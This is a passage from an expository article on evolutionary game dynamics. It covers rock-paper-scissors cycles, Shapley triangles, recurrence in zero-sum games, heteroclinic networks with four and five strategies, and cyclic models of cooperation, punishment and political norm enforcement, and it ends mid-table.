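When the cycle attracts, ln xᵢ can fall in proportion to T, so the left side need not vanish. Gaunersdorfer proved that the average then never converges. Each stay near a corner takes up a fixed fraction of the time elapsed so far, so even late stays pull the average towards that corner. The average ends up moving round the edges of a triangle inside the triangle of possible mixtures. Zeeman had noticed this without publishing it, and Hofbauer and Sigmund had proved it for the May–Leonard model.

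With losses of 2 and gains of 1, each stay is eventually twice as long as the one before. At the end of a stay near all-rock, the last three stays near rock, scissors and paper have lengths in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. The stays in earlier circuits are shorter but have the same ratio. This gives the following averages at the corners of the inner triangle.

| End of a stay near | Average share of rock | Average share of paper | Average share of scissors |
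|---|---|---|---|
| all rock | 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 |
| all paper | 2/7 | 4/7 | 1/7 |
| all scissors | 1/7 | 2/7 | 4/7 |

Rock's average share keeps swinging between 14 and 57 percent, and each swing takes eight times as long as the last, so an average over a million time units is no more reliable than one over a thousand. If losses are ten times as large as gains, the average swings between 0.9 and 90 percent. In general, at the end of each period when nearly the whole population plays rock, the average shares of rock, paper and scissors are in the ratio a₂a₃ : b₁b₃ : a₂b₁.

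These averages make the population look much more diverse than it is, because all three strategies have a substantial average share even though nearly everyone uses the same one at almost every moment. Permanence does not follow even when the average converges. Gaunersdorfer notes that some cycles attract even though the product of contraction rates equals the product of expansion rates. The stays then lengthen only linearly, and the average settles at the coexistence equilibrium while each strategy's successive minimum shares still tend to zero.

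*On Takens' Last Problem* treats Gaunersdorfer's result as an example of historic behaviour, in which averages never converge. In Bowen's example, a cycle between two saddles, a small change in the equations can break the cycle and end the historic behaviour. Historic behaviour can persist under such changes if the system has a boundary or a symmetry, and in evolutionary games the simplex provides the boundary.

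Average payoffs may converge even if average shares do not. *To Trust or Not to Trust* (2023) proves this for a cycle in a trust game between investors and trustees. The same is true of rock-paper-scissors if all three kinds of tie have the same payoff. The population spends almost all its time near the corners, where nearly every meeting is a tie, so its average payoff approaches the payoff for a tie.

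### The link to best-response dynamics

The inner triangle is also the limit cycle of the same games under the best response rule. While paper is the best response to the current mixture, the population moves in a straight line towards the all-paper corner. It turns towards the all-scissors corner once scissors earn more. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer named this limit cycle the Shapley triangle in 1995 and showed that the replicator equation's average shares move round it.

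The replicator equation itself explains the connection. Integrating the growth rates of two strategies gives

ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) = constant + T[πᵢ(z) − πⱼ(z)].

When T is large, even a small payoff advantage for strategy i over strategy j against the average mixture z makes xᵢ far larger than xⱼ, so nearly everyone uses the best response to z. Since dz/dT = (x − z)/T, the average moves towards the current mixture x, and therefore towards the best response to z. A population moves the same way under the best response rule, but z moves ever more slowly because the rule's time corresponds to ln T. Viossat (2012), in *Game dynamics and Nash equilibria*, cites work with Hofbauer and Sorin from 2009 on this link, and *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) uses it to explain why average shares often behave better than the shares themselves.

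The best response rule leads to the Shapley triangle, the set of mixtures against which the best response earns exactly zero. Suppose payoffs are normalised and the population is moving towards the best response i. Then the payoff πᵢ changes at rate −πᵢ, so the highest payoff decays exponentially to zero. With losses of 2 and gains of 1, for instance, the triangle includes the mixture (4/7, 1/7, 2/7) of rock, paper and scissors, against which rock and paper both earn 0 and scissors earn −1.

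Under the best response rule, the actual shares follow the triangle, so in this example none of them falls appreciably below one seventh in the long run. Under the replicator equation, only the average shares follow the triangle, and the lows of the actual shares tend to zero. Players who can work out which strategy would do best, and adopt it even if it is rare, therefore preserve all three strategies, while imitators nearly lose them in the same game.

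According to *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026), Benaïm and colleagues proposed predicting play in games with a single loop of this kind from the average mixture over one circuit of the Shapley polygon. The polygon generalises the triangle to games with more strategies.

### Zero-sum games: recurrence without an attracting cycle

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The simplest example with a cycle is rock-paper-scissors with wins of 1 and losses of −1, where the orbits are closed. *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (Boone and Piliouras, 2019) proves what replaces closed orbits when there are more strategies.

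If the game has a coexistence equilibrium x*, we can use its shares as the weights in P. Gains and losses cancel, so the average payoff is zero at every mixture. A newcomer who plays x* also earns zero on average, whatever the others do. So Ψ is zero everywhere and P never changes. Since P is zero on the boundary, a population that starts with all strategies can't approach the boundary.

How low a share can fall depends on where the population starts. In the first example, with half rock, 30 percent paper and 20 percent scissors, the product of the shares is 0.03, so no share can fall below about 17.7 percent. If 98 percent play rock and 1 percent play each of the other strategies, the minimum is about 0.04 percent. The game is therefore not permanent, and if a disturbance moves a population to an orbit with lower minima, the dynamics do not bring it back.

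The conserved quantity also helps to show that populations return near their starting points. Boone and Piliouras describe a population by the logarithms of the ratios between shares. In these coordinates, a patch of starting points changes shape as it moves but keeps the same volume. The orbits also stay within a bounded region, so the patch must eventually overlap its earlier positions. Poincaré's recurrence theorem then implies that almost every orbit returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The starting points of any exceptions together have zero volume. With more than three strategies, the shares may follow a complicated path that never repeats exactly.

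Boone and Piliouras prove that a zero-sum game is recurrent in this sense only if it has a coexistence equilibrium. Otherwise all populations approach the boundary, and every strategy that no equilibrium uses disappears in the limit. For example, if rock-paper-scissors has a fourth strategy that loses slightly to each of the others, that strategy's share tends to zero because an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors always earns more. The other three strategies remain.

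Average shares are also more informative in zero-sum games than near an attracting cycle. If a coexistence equilibrium is unique, the averages converge to it because the orbits stay away from the boundary. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* gives the example of Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. *On algorithmically boosting fixed-point computations* (2023) proves more generally that every limit of the average shares in a symmetric zero-sum game is a Nash equilibrium strategy. But near an attracting rock-paper-scissors cycle, the average keeps circling the Nash equilibrium at a distance.

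Recurrence depends on continuous adjustment. Boone and Piliouras report that if learners adjust in discrete steps, as in the multiplicative weights algorithm, the quantity that is constant under continuous adjustment grows and play moves to the boundary.

### A payoff matrix that changes to favour rare strategies

*Rock-Paper-Scissors, Differential Games and Biological Diversity* (Mai, Panageas and colleagues, 2017) extends the zero-sum result to a changing environment. In its model, common species deplete the resources they use, which shifts payoffs in favour of rare ones. Each species has a version of the payoff matrix that gives it an advantage μ over every other species. The current matrix is a weighted average of these versions, and the weights w₁, w₂ and so on follow their own replicator equation. The weight on a species' version grows relative to the other weights when that species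 is rarer than the others.

The product of the species' shares is no longer constant. Instead, Mai and colleagues show that the quantity

Σᵢ ln(1/xᵢ) + μ Σᵢ ln(1/wᵢ)

never changes. It would become infinite if any share or weight reached zero, so all of them stay above some positive level. They also show that volumes are preserved in suitable coordinates. Almost every combination of shares and weights therefore recurs, in the same approximate sense as in a fixed zero-sum game, whatever the number of species.

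Mai and colleagues conclude that no species goes extinct and that diversity is maintained. This is true for an infinite population, but the protection is weaker than permanence because the minimum shares depend on the starting point. If the weights start equal, for example, the product of the shares never falls below its starting value, but that value may already be tiny. The environment helps rare species, but it does not draw the community towards a stable mixture. The weights take time to respond, so a species may keep its advantage after it becomes common. The proof also requires every version of the matrix to be zero-sum, so it does not cover games in which losses exceed gains.

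### A cycle that eliminates every equilibrium strategy

So far, the attracting cycle has involved every strategy in the game. In a larger game, a population may approach a cycle among only some of the strategies and lose the rest. Viossat constructed a seven-strategy game in which the lost strategies include all those used in the only Nash equilibrium.

Strategies 1, 2 and 3 form one rock-paper-scissors game and strategies 5, 6 and 7 form another. In both, a loss has a payoff of −1 and a win has a payoff of ε, a small positive number. Strategy 4 provides a route from the first group to the second.

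| Payoff to | against 1, 2, 3 | against 4 | against 5, 6, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | rock-paper-scissors | −10 | −1/3 + ε |
| 4 | −2, −2, 2 | 0 | −1/3 |
| 5, 6, 7 | −1/3 | 10 | rock-paper-scissors |

The only Nash equilibrium is an equal mixture of strategies 1, 2 and 3. At this equilibrium, each of them earns −1/3 + ε/3, slightly more than strategies 5, 6 and 7 would and much more than strategy 4 would. But the equilibrium is unstable because losses exceed gains. A population near it spirals out towards the cycle among strategies 1, 2 and 3, and stays near each corner for longer each time. When nearly everyone plays strategy 3, strategy 4 earns 2 and spreads. Strategies 5, 6 and 7 earn 10 against strategy 4, so they spread next, and the population starts to cycle among them.

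An equal mixture of strategies 5, 6 and 7 would not last, because strategies 1, 2 and 3 earn more against it than its own members do. Cycling keeps strategies 1, 2 and 3 from invading. Hofbauer and Sigmund observe that when losses exceed gains, a rock-paper-scissors population earns less at its coexistence equilibrium than along the cycle. In Viossat's game, the average payoff among strategies 5, 6 and 7 is zero at the corners of their cycle and never falls below −1/4 between corners. Strategies 1, 2 and 3 earn about −1/3 against this group, so they decline.

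Viossat uses the non-converging averages to show that the process cannot repeat forever, with strategies 1, 2 and 3 recovering each time strategy 4 becomes rare again. Strategies 1, 2 and 3 all earn the same against any strategy outside their group, so their shares relative to one another follow an ordinary rock-paper-scissors game, except for a change of speed. Strategy 3's average share within the group must therefore repeatedly come close to its maximum on the Shapley triangle, 1/(1 + ε + ε²). This maximum exceeds 3/4 when ε is small, which is enough for strategy 4 to keep gaining on the group unless strategies 5, 6 and 7 have already become very common. The population eventually approaches the cycle among strategies 5, 6 and 7 from every starting mixture of all seven strategies, unless strategies 1, 2 and 3 start with exactly equal shares or strategies 5, 6 and 7 do.

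The first four strategies thus disappear in the limit, while each of the last three repeatedly returns to nearly 100 percent, with lows that tend to zero. The proof applies to ε below 1/48 and requires exact equalities between some payoffs. Viossat conjectures that small changes in the payoffs would not alter the outcome.

Viossat proved a version for the best response rule that still holds when payoffs change slightly, using a game with six strategies. Strategies 1, 2 and 3 again form the only Nash equilibrium. From almost every starting mixture, the population eventually stops switching to them, and their shares decay like e^(−t). Strategies 4, 5 and 6 then follow a Shapley triangle on which each has a share of at least 1/31, or about 3.2 percent.

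## Mathematical analysis of four or more strategies: competing cycles and lost strategies

In rock-paper-scissors, only one rare strategy can grow at each corner, so a cycling population has only one route. With more strategies, two rare ones may both be able to grow at the same corner, which makes that corner a branching point. The cycles that pass through it form a heteroclinic network, a connected set of two or more heteroclinic cycles that share saddles. These cycles may involve different strategies, so the route a population eventually follows determines which strategies keep returning and which disappear.

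### The race at a branching point

Suppose nearly everyone plays one strategy, and two rare strategies, A and B, grow at rates e_A and e_B from tiny shares ε_A and ε_B. Strategy A needs a time of about ln(1/ε_A)/e_A to become common, and B needs ln(1/ε_B)/e_B. The population therefore moves towards the all-A corner if

ε_A > ε_B^(e_A/e_B),

and towards the all-B corner if the inequality is reversed. With e_A = 1 and e_B = 0.8, a share of 10⁻¹⁰ for A is enough to tie with a share of 10⁻⁸ for B. Both strategies then need about 23 time units.

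A cycle that takes the A route cannot attract every population that starts near it. If A is absent, even a tiny share of B grows until the population reaches the all-B corner. The same happens if A is present but so rare that B takes over first, and such populations exist arbitrarily close to the cycle. The cycle is therefore not asymptotically stable, which would require every population that starts close enough to stay close and approach it. The network as a whole can still be asymptotically stable because it contains both routes.

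Mathematicians use weaker notions of stability for the individual cycles. Castro, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) distinguish three cases in *Stability of cycles in a game of Rock-Scissors-Paper-Lizard-Spock*.

- Essential asymptotic stability, which Melbourne introduced in 1991: almost all populations that start near the cycle stay near it and approach it. The exceptions make up a fraction that tends to zero as the starting distance shrinks.
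- Fragmentary asymptotic stability, which Podvigina introduced in 2012: within any distance of the cycle, however small, there is a set of starting points with positive volume from which populations stay within that distance and approach the cycle. This set may be a tiny fraction of the points nearby.
- Complete instability: within some distance of the cycle, the set of such starting points has zero volume.

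In the example with growth rates of 1 and 0.8, if we choose the shares of A and B at random below a small limit δ, B becomes common before A does in a fraction δ^0.25/2.25 of cases. This is about 4 percent for δ = 10⁻⁴ and 0.4 percent for δ = 10⁻⁸. A cycle that follows the slower-growing strategy at any corner can therefore be fragmentarily stable at best. Castro and Lohse (2014) show in *Stability in simple heteroclinic networks in R⁴* that a network may still be quite stable when none of its cycles has strong stability properties.

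### Networks with four strategies

A path between two corners can run in only one direction, so four corners can form a network in only three ways:

- two loops of three, such as 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 and 1 → 2 → 4 → 1
- a loop of four with a shortcut, such as 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 1 and 1 → 2 → 4 → 1
- all three of these loops together.

In *Heteroclinic networks on the tetrahedron* (1994), Brannath examined whether a population in these networks could approach more than one cycle. In some networks, two cycles that share a path can each attract populations from different starting points. If both cycles attract populations and each contains three strategies, the starting shares determine whether strategy 3 or strategy 4 disappears.

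The third network describes the four-species Jungle Game, named after a Chinese board game. The species form a hierarchy in which each beats every species ranked below it, except that the bottom species beats the top one. The bottom species therefore replaces a population of the top species, and either the second or the third can then replace the bottom species.

Castro, Ferreira and Labouriau (2024), in *Stability of cycles and survival in a jungle game with four species*, prove that the third-ranked species disappears under certain conditions. Their model uses competition equations with equal basic growth rates, so it is equivalent to a replicator equation. The proof requires every contraction rate to exceed every expansion rate, and both gains and losses to be larger between species two ranks apart than between neighbours in the hierarchy. A further inequality ensures that the whole network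 is asymptotically stable. Under these conditions, the cycle top → bottom → second → top, which omits the third-ranked species, is essentially asymptotically stable, and the other two cycles are completely unstable.

We can see why from the growth rates in one of their simulations. The third species declines at rate 1.2 near the all-top corner, grows at 0.65 near the all-bottom corner and declines at 1 near the all-second corner. If the population spends 10 time units near all-top, the next two stays last about 14 and 24. The third species' share changes by factors of about e^(−12), e^(9.3) and e^(−24), which leaves it with about 2 × 10⁻¹² of its earlier share after one circuit. Later circuits are longer. In the simulation, the third species started ten times as common as each of the others but disappeared after a few brief returns.

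The remaining three species approach an attracting rock-paper-scissors cycle, so each of them keeps returning, but without permanence.

The same result implies that a newcomer to rock-paper-scissors disappears if it beats only one of the three original strategies and replaces one of them if it beats two. If only rock beats the newcomer, for example, scissors disappear. The newcomer has the same relations to rock and paper as scissors had, and it also beats scissors. Adding a strategy therefore does not increase the number that persist in this model, though other rankings of the growth rates may produce different outcomes.

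### Odd and even numbers of competitors

In the Jungle Game, one member of every pair of species displaces the other. If some pairs do not compete, the species in those pairs can coexist and form alliances. Whether these alliances end the cycling depends on whether the number of species in the loop is odd or even.

In a loop with an even number of species, where each species harms only one neighbour, the species form two alliances, each made up of every second species. With four species, one that grows helps its ally by suppressing the species that harms that ally. Under strong competition, either alliance can exclude the other, depending on the starting densities. Half of the species then coexist stably and the other half disappear.

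An odd loop cannot split into two such alliances. In a loop of three, a growing species suppresses the species that holds back its enemy, so the enemy eventually takes over. Larger odd loops also cycle when competition is strong, but their saddles are groups of species that do not compete with one another. In a loop of N species, each group has (N − 1)/2 members, so a loop of five cycles through pairs.

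Murdie, Abrams and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Parity in Cyclically Competing Communities*, follow the change from a loop of three to a loop of four in a single model:

du/dt = u(1 − u − αv)
dv/dt = v(1 − v − αw)
dw/dt = w(1 − w − εαz − (1 − ε)αu)
dz/dt = z(1 − z − αu).

Here α is the strength of competition, and ε determines how much of the pressure on w comes from z instead of u. At ε = 0, the species u, v and w form a rock-paper-scissors loop, and u also harms z, which harms no other species. At ε = 1, z has replaced u as the competitor of w, and the four species form a loop with two possible alliances, u with w and v with z.

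The transition is not gradual. For α = 2.8, Murdie and colleagues' formulas and simulations give the outcomes below. Where a row lists several outcomes, the starting densities determine which occurs.

| ε | Long-run outcome | Species that disappear |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.227 | cycle u → v → w → (w with z) → u | none |
| 0.227–0.275 | the same cycle | none |
| | steady mixture of all four | none |
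| 0.275–0.286 | limit cycle of all four | none |
| | steady mixture of v, w and z | u |
| 0.286–0.357 | cycle u → v → w → (w with z) → u | none |
| | steady mixture of v, w and z | u |
| 0.357–0.413 | cycle u → v → w → z → u | none |
| | v with z | u and w |
| 0.413–0.533 | cycle u → v → w → u | z |
| | v with z | u and w |
| 0.533–0.770 | steady mixture of u, v and w | z |
| | v with z | u and w |
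| above 0.770 | u with w | v and z |
| | v with z | u and w |

The cycles in the first four ranges include a saddle where w and z coexist. When w is common and ε is below 1/α, z can grow without displacing w, because z harms w only slightly and w does not harm z. The two species then coexist until u, which neither of them harms, becomes common and suppresses both. If ε exceeds 1/α, z displaces w and the saddle contains only z.

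The steady mixtures and the limit cycle keep their species' shares away from zero, but the heteroclinic cycles do not, even where the table lists no species as disappearing. In a narrow range just above ε = 0.286, the limit cycle, the heteroclinic cycle and the mixture of v, w and z all attract nearby populations. A disturbance could therefore move a community from the limit cycle's safe oscillations to the heteroclinic cycle's ever longer swings, or to the mixture without u.

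For most values of ε, very strong competition favours the alliance of v and z, because u and z both harm w. Under such competition, cycles attract only when ε is close to 0 or 1.

### Four strategies in zero-sum games

A similar difference between odd and even numbers appears when one player's gain equals the other's loss. Suppose strategy 1 beats 2 with payoff k₁, 2 beats 3 with k₂, 3 beats 4 with k₃, and 4 beats 1 with k₄, while the other pairs tie. *Saddles, arrows, and spirals* identifies a combination of the shares that changes exponentially in cyclic competition among four species. Under the replicator equation for this game, we can write it as

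Q = x₁^(k₂+k₃) x₃^(k₁+k₄) / [x₂^(k₃+k₄) x₄^(k₁+k₂)],

which grows at the constant rate k₁k₃ − k₂k₄. If this rate is positive, strategies 2 and 4 disappear, and if it is negative, strategies 1 and 3 disappear. In this game the payoffs, rather than the starting shares, determine which alliance wins.

All four strategies persist only if the two products are exactly equal. *On Coexistence of Conservative Replicator Dynamics with Four Strategies* (Yin, Chen and Sinopoli, 2026) proves the general condition for zero-sum games with four strategies. The determinant of the payoff matrix must be zero, and the graph of which strategy beats which must contain a cycle. When both hold, every population with all four strategies follows a closed orbit or stays at an equilibrium.

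The determinant of a zero-sum payoff matrix is always zero when the number of strategies is odd, so changing the payoffs cannot violate that part of the condition. Zero-sum rock-paper-scissors therefore has closed orbits whatever the sizes of its three payoffs, whereas a loop of four strategies generally loses two of them.

Some games that treat four strategies alike contain no such loop. Wang, Wu and Ruan (2013), in *Global Dynamics and Bifurcations in a Four-Dimensional Replicator System*, study one with rotational symmetry and show that it has no periodic orbits. Each strategy earns the same payoff against either neighbour, so the game favours neither direction around the ring. Because the payoff matrix is symmetric, the average payoff rises until the population reaches an equilibrium. For some payoffs, only one strategy survives.

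### Rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock

With five strategies, every corner can be a branching point. In rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, each strategy beats two others and loses to the other two. Rock loses to paper and Spock, paper to scissors and lizard, scissors to rock and Spock, Spock to paper and lizard, and lizard to rock and scissors.

We can arrange the strategies in a ring in the order rock, paper, scissors, Spock, lizard. Each can give way to the strategy one place ahead (an A step) or three places ahead (a B step). A loop closes when its steps add up to a multiple of five places. This allows four types of cycle in which no strategy repeats.

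| Steps | Example | Strategies involved |
|---|---|---|
| A repeated five times | rock → paper → scissors → Spock → lizard → rock | all five |
| B repeated five times (the star) | rock → Spock → paper → lizard → scissors → rock | all five |
| AAB | rock → paper → scissors → rock | three |
| ABBB | rock → paper → lizard → scissors → rock | four |

The cycles of three and four strategies each have five equivalent versions, one for each starting place on the ring. For example, the AAB cycle that starts with paper leaves out rock and lizard instead of Spock and lizard.

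*Stability of cycling behaviour near a heteroclinic network model...* (Postlethwaite and Rucklidge, 2020) analyses a symmetric model with two expansion rates, e_A and e_B, and two contraction rates, c_A and c_B. Near the all-rock corner, paper grows at e_A, Spock grows at e_B, lizard declines at c_A and scissors decline at c_B. Shifting the strategies round the ring gives the rates at the other corners. The paper extends the return-map method to any repeating order of visits by multiplying together one matrix for each step.

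Castro and colleagues prove that the network is asymptotically stable if e_B < e_A ≤ 1 and both contraction rates exceed e_A. Under these conditions, at most one of the A, star and AAB cycles is attracting, even in the fragmentary sense. With e_A = 1, e_B = 0.8 and c_B = 3, their inequalities give the following ranges.

| c_A | Order of visits that attracts | Strategies that keep returning |
|---|---|---|
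| 1–1.22 | AAB | three |
| 1.22–1.55 | none of the four basic cycles | depends on the order |
| 1.55–2.4 | star | all five |
| above 2.4 | A repeated | all five |

In the first range, the starting shares determine which version of the AAB cycle the population approaches, and so which two strategies disappear. In the last range, the A cycle is guaranteed to be at least fragmentarily stable, and it is essentially stable if c_A exceeds 3.2. For these expansion rates, the ABBB cycle, which loses one strategy, can attract only if c_B exceeds 6.25. When it does, the star also attracts from other starting points.

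The boundary at c_A = 1.22 depends on whether Spock can invade the rock-paper-scissors cycle. Spock grows near the all-rock and all-scissors corners but declines at rate 3 near the all-paper corner. As c_A increases, the population spends more time near all-scissors and all-rock relative to all-paper, which gives Spock more time to recover. Once c_A exceeds 1.22, Spock becomes common at the all-rock corner before paper does, and the population leaves the AAB cycle. Lizard is less able to invade because it grows only near all-paper.

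Between 1.22 and 1.55, populations can settle into longer repeating orders. In one that Postlethwaite and Rucklidge found, AABBB, the population visits rock, paper, scissors, rock and then Spock. The next five visits repeat this pattern one place further round the ring, starting with paper. The full order repeats after 25 visits and includes all five strategies, although some return sooner than others.

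Postlethwaite and Rucklidge calculated 34 regions of payoffs, each with a different repeating order, and conjectured that infinitely many overlapping regions fill the gap. Between two neighbouring regions there is often another whose order combines theirs. Elsewhere, a small change in payoffs replaces an A step with two B steps that lead to the same strategy, so the population goes, for example, from rock to Spock to paper instead of directly from rock to paper.

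Most of these orders have weak local stability, and the fraction of starting points that follow them tends to zero as the points get closer to the network. Postlethwaite and Rucklidge nevertheless found them easily from random starting points. Many populations follow other orders before settling into one of these, so an order may attract far more populations than its local stability suggests.

The same model can also preserve all five strategies without long swings. The equal mixture is stable if e_A − c_A and e_B − c_B are both positive and neither is more than about 2.6 times the other. For other payoffs, populations approach a heteroclinic cycle whose saddles are mixtures of three strategies. A mixture of rock, paper and scissors gives way to one of paper, scissors and Spock, and so on. At any moment most players are spread across three strategies, rather than nearly all using the same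 one, but the successive lows in each strategy's share of the population still tend to zero.

### When the order of visits is unpredictable

A population may also approach a network without ever settling into a repeating order. Chawanya (1995), in *A New Type of Irregular Motion in a Class of Game Dynamics Systems*, found this in a deterministic replicator equation with five strategies. The population stays near successive saddles for exponentially longer times, as it does near an ordinary attracting cycle, but the order and relative lengths of the stays remain irregular.

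Chawanya explains the irregularity by following the logarithms of the strategies' shares. Near a saddle, each logarithm changes at a constant rate until a rare strategy becomes common. Doubling all the logarithms doubles the length of each stay near a saddle but doesn't change the order in which strategies become common. The order therefore depends only on the ratios between the logarithms, even as the logarithms grow in magnitude without limit.

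In Chawanya's example, the saddles include a mixture of strategies 3 and 4, which strategy 5 can invade. At that moment only strategies 1 and 2 are rare, so a single ratio between their logarithms determines the visits that follow. One possible sequence is

(3 with 4) → 5 → (1 with 5) → 2 → 3 → (3 with 4).

There are two other sequences, and each circuit produces a new ratio that determines which sequence comes next. Whether the ratio settles depends on X, the payoff to strategy 3 against strategy 1. If X is below about 0.247, populations approach the sequence above and repeat it. If X is larger, small differences in the ratio grow from one circuit to the next, and the three sequences follow one another chaotically. In both cases all five strategies keep returning, but their minimum levels tend to zero, so the system is not permanent.

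Chawanya also shows that this behaviour requires at least five strategies. With n strategies, the logarithm of the common strategy's frequency is close to zero and the overall scale of the logarithms does not affect the order, which leaves n − 2 quantities. Four strategies leave only two quantities, which is too few for chaotic motion in continuous time. A four-strategy network can therefore have several routes, but a population that approaches it cannot keep switching among them irregularly forever.

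A population can visit the corners irregularly whether or not the network attracts, so we have to follow the minimum shares over many visits to distinguish the two cases. In rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock with e_A = 1, e_B = 0.8, c_A = 1.2 and c_B = 0.7, Postlethwaite and Rucklidge found irregular visits with longer and longer stays. When they reduced c_B to 0.5, the simulated population still visited the corners irregularly, but its lowest shares no longer tended to decrease. The network began to attract only when they raised c_A above about 1.3.

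## Models of cooperation, punishment and regulation that produce cycles

In a social dilemma, people who exploit cooperators earn more than the cooperators do, so cooperation disappears if these are the only two strategies. Cooperation can return if a third strategy replaces the exploiters and cooperators then replace that strategy. The three strategies form a rock-paper-scissors loop, but the loop does not always produce an attracting heteroclinic cycle. In some models the populations follow closed orbits, and in others they keep cycling only because mutation brings back lost strategies.

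### Abstaining from a public good

In a typical public goods game, six players each receive 10 dollars and decide how much to put into a common pool. The experimenter triples the pool and divides it equally among all six. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 30 dollars. But each dollar returns only 50 cents to the player who contributed it, so a selfish player contributes nothing.

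In *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games* (2001) and two journal papers from 2002, Hauert, De Monte and colleagues added the option of abstaining for a small fixed income. They took the idea from Rousseau's story of a stag hunt, in which a hunter can leave the party and catch a hare alone. In their model, N players meet at random, and those who join the game contribute either 1 or nothing. The pool is multiplied by a factor r between 1 and N. Abstainers earn σ, which is more than each player earns in a group of free riders but less than the r − 1 each earns in a group of contributors. A player who joins but finds no partners also earns σ.

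Free riders replace contributors, and abstainers replace free riders. Contributors can then return because groups are small when most people abstain. In a group of S participants, a contributor gets back r/S of their own contribution, so contributing pays if S is less than r. EvoLudo's *Volunteering in Public Goods games* gives the same explanation. If z is the share of abstainers, averaging over group sizes gives contributors an advantage over free riders of

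A(z) = r(1 − z^N)/(N(1 − z)) − 1 − (r − 1)z^(N−1).

Let f be the share of contributors among those willing to participate. The replicator equation then becomes

df/dt = f(1 − f)A(z)
dz/dt = z(1 − z)(1 − z^(N−1))[σ − (r − 1)f].

Dividing both rates by f(1 − f)z(1 − z)(1 − z^(N−1)) changes only the speed of motion along each path. The rate for f then depends only on z, and the rate for z only on f. A function of f plus a function of z therefore stays constant along every path, so no cycle or mixture can attract nearby paths.

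When nearly everyone abstains, almost every group that forms is a pair, and contributing to a pair raises a player's own payoff only if r is greater than 2. When r is greater than 2, the conserved quantity tends to minus infinity at every edge of the triangle, so a population with all three strategies can't approach the boundary and follows a closed orbit around the coexistence equilibrium. With six players, r = 3 and σ = 1, about 57 percent abstain at this equilibrium, and the rest divide equally between contributing and free riding.

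If r is 2 or less, free riders always earn more than contributors. Contributors may spread briefly when abstainers are common, but their share among participants keeps falling. Once that share is below σ/(r − 1), abstaining yields a higher payoff than participating, and the population returns to universal abstention.

EvoLudo, Hauert's website on evolutionary games, describes the boundary of the triangle as a heteroclinic cycle in both cases. The cycle is unusual because, as Topaz points out, the growth rate of rare contributors tends to zero at the all-abstainer corner. A contributor needs a partner, so a small share x of contributors grows at a rate proportional to x². In the six-player example, dx/dt is about 5x², and contributors take roughly 200 time units to grow from one in a thousand to one in ten. At a constant growth rate of 1, they would take fewer than 5. The product condition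 for rock-paper-scissors therefore doesn't apply.

For r above 2, optional participation preserves both cooperation and free riding, and a laboratory experiment has reproduced each step of the loop. But the population is not permanent, because the minimum shares depend on where it starts. On a closed orbit, every strategy's average growth rate is zero, so each strategy earns the same on average as abstainers, and players gain nothing on average from the public good.

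The model assumes that abstainers do not affect the public good. *Optional participation only provides a narrow scope for sustaining cooperation* (2024) instead lets them add to the good or damage it, whether or not they benefit. Cooperation then survives only in a narrow range of cases.

### Tit-for-tat and the return of defectors

When the same two players meet repeatedly, they can respond to each other's earlier moves. *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) studies three strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. One always cooperates, one always defects, and the third, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The model subtracts a small amount c from tit-for-tat's payoff because its players have to keep track of their opponents.

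Suppose a pair plays ten rounds. In each round, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0. This game gives the following invasion rates.

| Growth rate when rare | among always-cooperate | among always-defect | among tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| always cooperate | 0 | −10 | c |
| always defect | 20 | 0 | −16 + c |
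| tit-for-tat | −c | −1 − c | 0 |

Unconditional cooperators replace tit-for-tat because they avoid its cost, and defectors then replace the cooperators. But under the replicator equation, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperators both decline when rare among defectors, so the all-defector corner is not a saddle and there is no heteroclinic cycle. Tit-for-tat can displace defectors only if its share is above (1 + c)/17, which is about 11 percent for c = 0.8.

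There is also a coexistence equilibrium, where the share of defectors is c/9. Its average normalised payoff is negative for any small positive c, so it repels. Almost every population therefore eventually consists only of defectors. A population may pass through tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation on the way, but it does not cycle.

The cycle can continue because mutation keeps producing tit-for-tat players and, in a finite population, their number occasionally rises above the threshold by chance. The population then moves from defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation, and back to defection. The intervals between these changes are random and do not systematically lengthen the way they would near an attracting heteroclinic cycle.

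The threshold is a share of the population, so larger populations need more tit-for-tat players to reach it. With c = 0.8, the threshold is about 11 players in a population of 100 and 106 in a population of 1,000. If players reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, the chance that a single tit-for-tat mutant takes over contains a factor of roughly e^(−0.01N), where N is the population size. This factor is 0.37 for a population of 100 and less than 0.0001 for a population of 1,000, so very large populations rarely escape from defection.

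If tit-for-tat has no cost (c = 0), unconditional cooperators have no advantage over it and can replace it only by chance. A low cost therefore makes cooperation last longer by keeping the population near tit-for-tat. Defectors quickly replace unconditional cooperators whatever the value of c. Imhof and colleagues found that the population can spend almost all its time at tit-for-tat, even though universal defection is the only strict Nash equilibrium, a state in which anyone who switched would do worse. Cooperation is common most of the time in this case, but it depends on a continuing supply of mutants.

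### Defenders, disruptors and a public that withholds punishment

Some models with punishment have an attracting heteroclinic cycle. In *Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in a population with probabilistic corrupt enforcers* (2019), punishers who may take bribes replace defectors, cooperators replace punishers, and defectors replace cooperators. For some payoffs, populations with all three strategies approach this cycle on the boundary. Their motion never becomes periodic, and the lowest share that cooperators reach on each circuit tends to zero, although the paper describes the final state as periodic and concludes that cooperation avoids collapse.

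Topaz applies the same kind of loop to politics. Disruptors violate democratic norms, as when a leader packs a court with loyalists, and defenders oppose these violations. People using the third strategy, the non-punishing public, tolerate the violations and penalise those who confront the disruptors. Politicians and citizens belong to one population, and anyone can switch strategy.

The model has the invasion rates below, where the a's, b's and c_P are positive and each subscript refers to the rare strategy. D stands for defenders, P for the public and A for anti-institutional disruptors.

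| Growth rate when rare | among defenders | among non-punishers | among disruptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| defenders | 0 | −a_D | b_D |
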